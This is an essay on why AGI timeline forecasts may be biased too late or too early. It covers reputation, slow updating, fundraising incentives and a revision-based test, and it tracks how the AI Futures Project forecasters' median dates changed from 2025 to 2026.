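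An experiment suggests that concern for reputation can distort reports. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, evaluators judged how well informed participants were by comparing their reports with the actual outcome. Participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. Few outcomes are as uncertain as the date of AGI, which is a reason to expect less distortion in forecasts of it. But the experiment's evaluators soon learned the outcome, while people judging an AGI forecaster in 2026 can only compare the forecast with other people's forecasts.

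Scientists may also favour undramatic claims. In 2013 Brysse and co-authors argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", partly because of professional norms of restraint and scepticism. The same norms could explain why researchers at machine-learning conferences give later dates than AI companies do. But they can't be the main reason for the errors about recent milestones, because superforecasters, who have no academic reputation to protect, underestimated AI by more than the experts did in the 2022 tournament.

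Concern for reputation can also push a forecast in either direction. A professor who privately expects human-level AI in 2035 would give a later date if colleagues say 2050, while an engineer with the same private estimate would give an earlier date at a company where everyone says 2028.

Forecasters can also have good reasons to stay close to their colleagues. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated from Anthropic's staff surveys that the speed-up AI gives to programmers, measured as the part above 1, was doubling about every three and a half months. He used five months instead, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought growth was slower. In the group's simplest model, the speed-up has to rise from 2 to 20 before AI counts as an automated coder, so the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At five months each, the model gives May 2028, six months later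 than the November 2027 it would have given at three and a half. Deferring to two people he respects was reasonable, because staff surveys probably overstate the speed-up.

### Too little change after new evidence

In 1966 the psychologists Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards used bags of poker chips to study how people change their minds. Suppose one bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is the reverse. Someone tosses a coin to choose a bag, then draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. The chance that this is the mostly red bag is 97%, but Edwards later wrote that people typically say 70% to 80%. They move in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this conservatism, a word that forecasters also use in two other, opposite senses.

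Todd describes two mistakes of his own that had a similar effect. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend. As a result, many of his forecasts ended up about halfway between the two trends, but the faster one lasted.

The error from splitting the difference grows with time. Over two years, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows 11-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. A forecast halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, at 26-fold, would be too low by a factor of about 2.4 if the fast trend continued and too high by the same factor if the old trend returned. Splitting the difference was therefore a fair response to uncertainty at first, and became a mistake only as evidence for the faster trend built up.

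Other forecasters may have done much the same. Until the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, which is halfway between seven months and four. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, new models then stayed on the fast trend, and the two forecasters shortened their estimates.

Todd's other mistake was to misread growth on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who adds two points every six months expects 12% two years later, whereas someone who doubles the score expects 64%. Doubling becomes a bad rule near the top of the scale because scores can't exceed 100%, but most of the benchmarks that surprised forecasters started near the bottom. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts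 improved afterwards.

Forecasters can guess too low without being slow to update. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, even a perfectly honest forecast lies between the general view and the forecaster's own evidence, so it tends to be too moderate when the outcome is extreme. They show this with predictions of American economic growth collected by *Business Week* from 1972 to 1993, which were often too moderate in unusually good or bad years. If AI progress in 2025 and 2026 was exceptional, good forecasters would have underestimated it too.

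### Reasons for dates that are too early

Companies that need money have the opposite incentive to the cautious researcher. Investors may forgive a product that arrives late, but they will not fund a company that puts its main product decades away. If a forecast that is a year too late is three times as bad for a company as one that is a year too early, the lognormal forecast gives a stated date of mid-2030, more than two years before the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) says that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. They may have been sincere, since they also saw the newest models first, and no study has separated the effect of fundraising from that of inside knowledge.

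An early date carries even less reputational risk if the forecaster gives no probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says Anthropic had not made clear how likely it thought its prediction was, although phrases such as "we expect" suggest more than 50%. The article expects the prediction to have been clearly proven wrong by mid-2027. It guesses that AI might double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies by early 2027. That now looks too low, because METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall progress has doubled implies a larger gain in research work. The article's forecast could therefore be too late even if Anthropic's date is too early.

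Early dates get more attention even when forecasters try to be careful. Readers remembered the title of the *AI 2027* scenario, which named the year its authors considered most likely, a year earlier than their medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post published with the scenario, explains that they kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change".

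The same confusion later led newspapers to overstate how far the forecast had moved back. When the group published a new model at the end of 2025, *The Guardian* and *The Independent* compared the old most likely year with the new model's median-type result. AI Futures Project complained that the newspapers had also presented Lifland's settings, the website's default, as Kokotajlo's view. Publicizing an early date can therefore lead to misleading reports that a forecaster has retreated from it.

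Lifland tried to allow for optimists being more likely to choose the field. In 2021 he assumed that people interested in AI and AI safety leaned towards early dates, and his own median for transformative AI was about 2060.

### A test based on revisions

A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict which way her forecast will move next. Suppose Clara gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 and is waiting for a report that will move her to 60% if it is favourable and 40% if it isn't. She must think the two results equally likely. If she thought a favourable report twice as likely as an unfavourable one, her average probability after reading it would be about 53%, and she should say 53% now.

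The changes need to balance on average, but upward and downward changes don't have to be equally frequent. Clara could have an 80% chance of moving up to 55% and a 20% chance of falling to 30%, which also averages 50%. Counting how often a forecaster moved earlier or later is therefore only a rough test.

Median dates also drift later with each year that passes without AGI. In the lognormal example, the median starts at the end of 2032. If the forecaster learns nothing except that AGI hasn't arrived, the median moves to January 2033 by the end of 2027, to spring 2034 by the end of 2029, and to early 2037 by the end of 2032. If a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in each remaining year, given that it hasn't yet, the median moves a full year later every year. We would therefore expect even a perfect forecaster to make small revisions towards later dates as long as AGI hasn't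 arrived. Repeated revisions towards earlier dates run against this drift, so they are harder to explain without surprises or slow updating.

Metaculus users' forecasts have mostly moved earlier. According to 80,000 Hours, their median date for the first general AI system was about 50 years away in 2020 and 2031 by December 2024. Around the time of the 2022 forecasting tournament, it was 2040. By March 2026 the median had moved later, to September 2032, a change that the passage of time alone could roughly explain. By October it had moved earlier again, to November 2030.

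The fall of about 39 years in the Metaculus forecast between 2020 and 2024 looks like slow updating, which crowds are prone to. Economists have found that the average of many forecasts can react too little to news even when individuals react too much, because each person has some information that the others lack. But language models improved abruptly in those years, and that one large surprise could account for much of the change. The crowd's membership also changed. The trend did not continue after the end of 2024, and Metaculus dates got no earlier over the next 15 months.

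The AI Futures Project has left a more detailed record of its forecasts. The table shows its median dates for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates are calculated from the group's statement that its medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
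| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | Close to the end of 2027 | Close to the end of 2027 |

The last row is approximate, because in November Lifland and colleagues gave a range of probabilities for arrival before 2028 instead of separate medians.

Forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 for several reasons. Lifland corrected his model and lowered his estimate of how much AI was helping researchers, while Kokotajlo thought events were moving more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he now thought full automation of AI research within three years was roughly half as likely as he had before. He calculated that if the length of tasks AI could do doubled every 170 days, AI would need four more years to do month-long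 tasks with 80% reliability. Forecasters adopted a faster doubling rate in 2026, which shortens that wait considerably.

In August 2026 the dates moved slightly earlier again. In the chart published by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from mid-2028 in April to November 2027, and Lifland's moved from mid-2030 to January 2030. Part of that change may have come from the group's decision in August that its forecasts would assume development as fast as technically possible, a condition it had not applied consistently before.

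From the start of 2025 to November 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date later four times in a row and then earlier three times in a row. If the order were random, there would be about a 6% chance (2 of 35 possible orders) that all the later moves would be grouped together and all the earlier moves would be too. This suggests that he changes his mind in steps, so that one revision partly predicts the next. But the evidence is weak, because the record comes from posts and remarks made at irregular intervals, and two of them may reflect a single change of mind.

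The jump in November caused an argument about the same point. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought many people were "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. He also feared that some were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. His first complaint is partly fair, because Anthropic had published evidence of a speed-up by September. But outsiders had good reason to discount a company's claims about itself until METR had checked them, so a large revision after that check was reasonable, though it may have been too large.

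### How far to correct a published date

Readers can correct some forecasts without guessing at the forecasters' motives. To estimate a median, they need to move a date later if it is the forecaster's most likely year or if it assumes no pause in AI development. They usually need to move an old survey's dates earlier if the same group has since given earlier dates in answer to the same question.

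A forecaster's motives are more often a reason to widen the uncertainty around a date than to change the date. Suppose a stranger says late 2032, the forecast has the lognormal shape, and one kind of error might be up to twice as bad for this person as the other. Their true median could be as far back as early 2031 if predicting too early is worse for them, or as late as mid-2035 if predicting too late is worse. A reader who doesn't know which applies should allow for that whole range, but has no reason to move the central estimate from late 2032.

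A record of errors in one direction is better grounds for a correction. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2038, but the milestones in their past predictions arrived in half the time they expected. If the same error applies to AGI, the 12-year wait shrinks to six. But errors about benchmarks may not carry over to AGI. A reader who thinks the error is as likely to carry over as not should expect a wait of about eight and a half years, until mid-2035.

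Forecasters may already have made this correction. Todd changed his method at the end of 2025, so subtracting several years from his forecasts since then would make the same correction twice. The AI Futures forecasts from November 2026 already account for the surprise in METR's report, so they are now at risk from overreaction as much as from slow updating.

Lifland's history shows how large a mistaken correction can be. In 2021 he discounted the early dates of AI enthusiasts. He moved his median from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022, when he admitted that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. By April 2025 it was 2031, for a somewhat different definition. His discount may have been reasonable on the evidence he had, but within four years his median had moved nearly three decades earlier.
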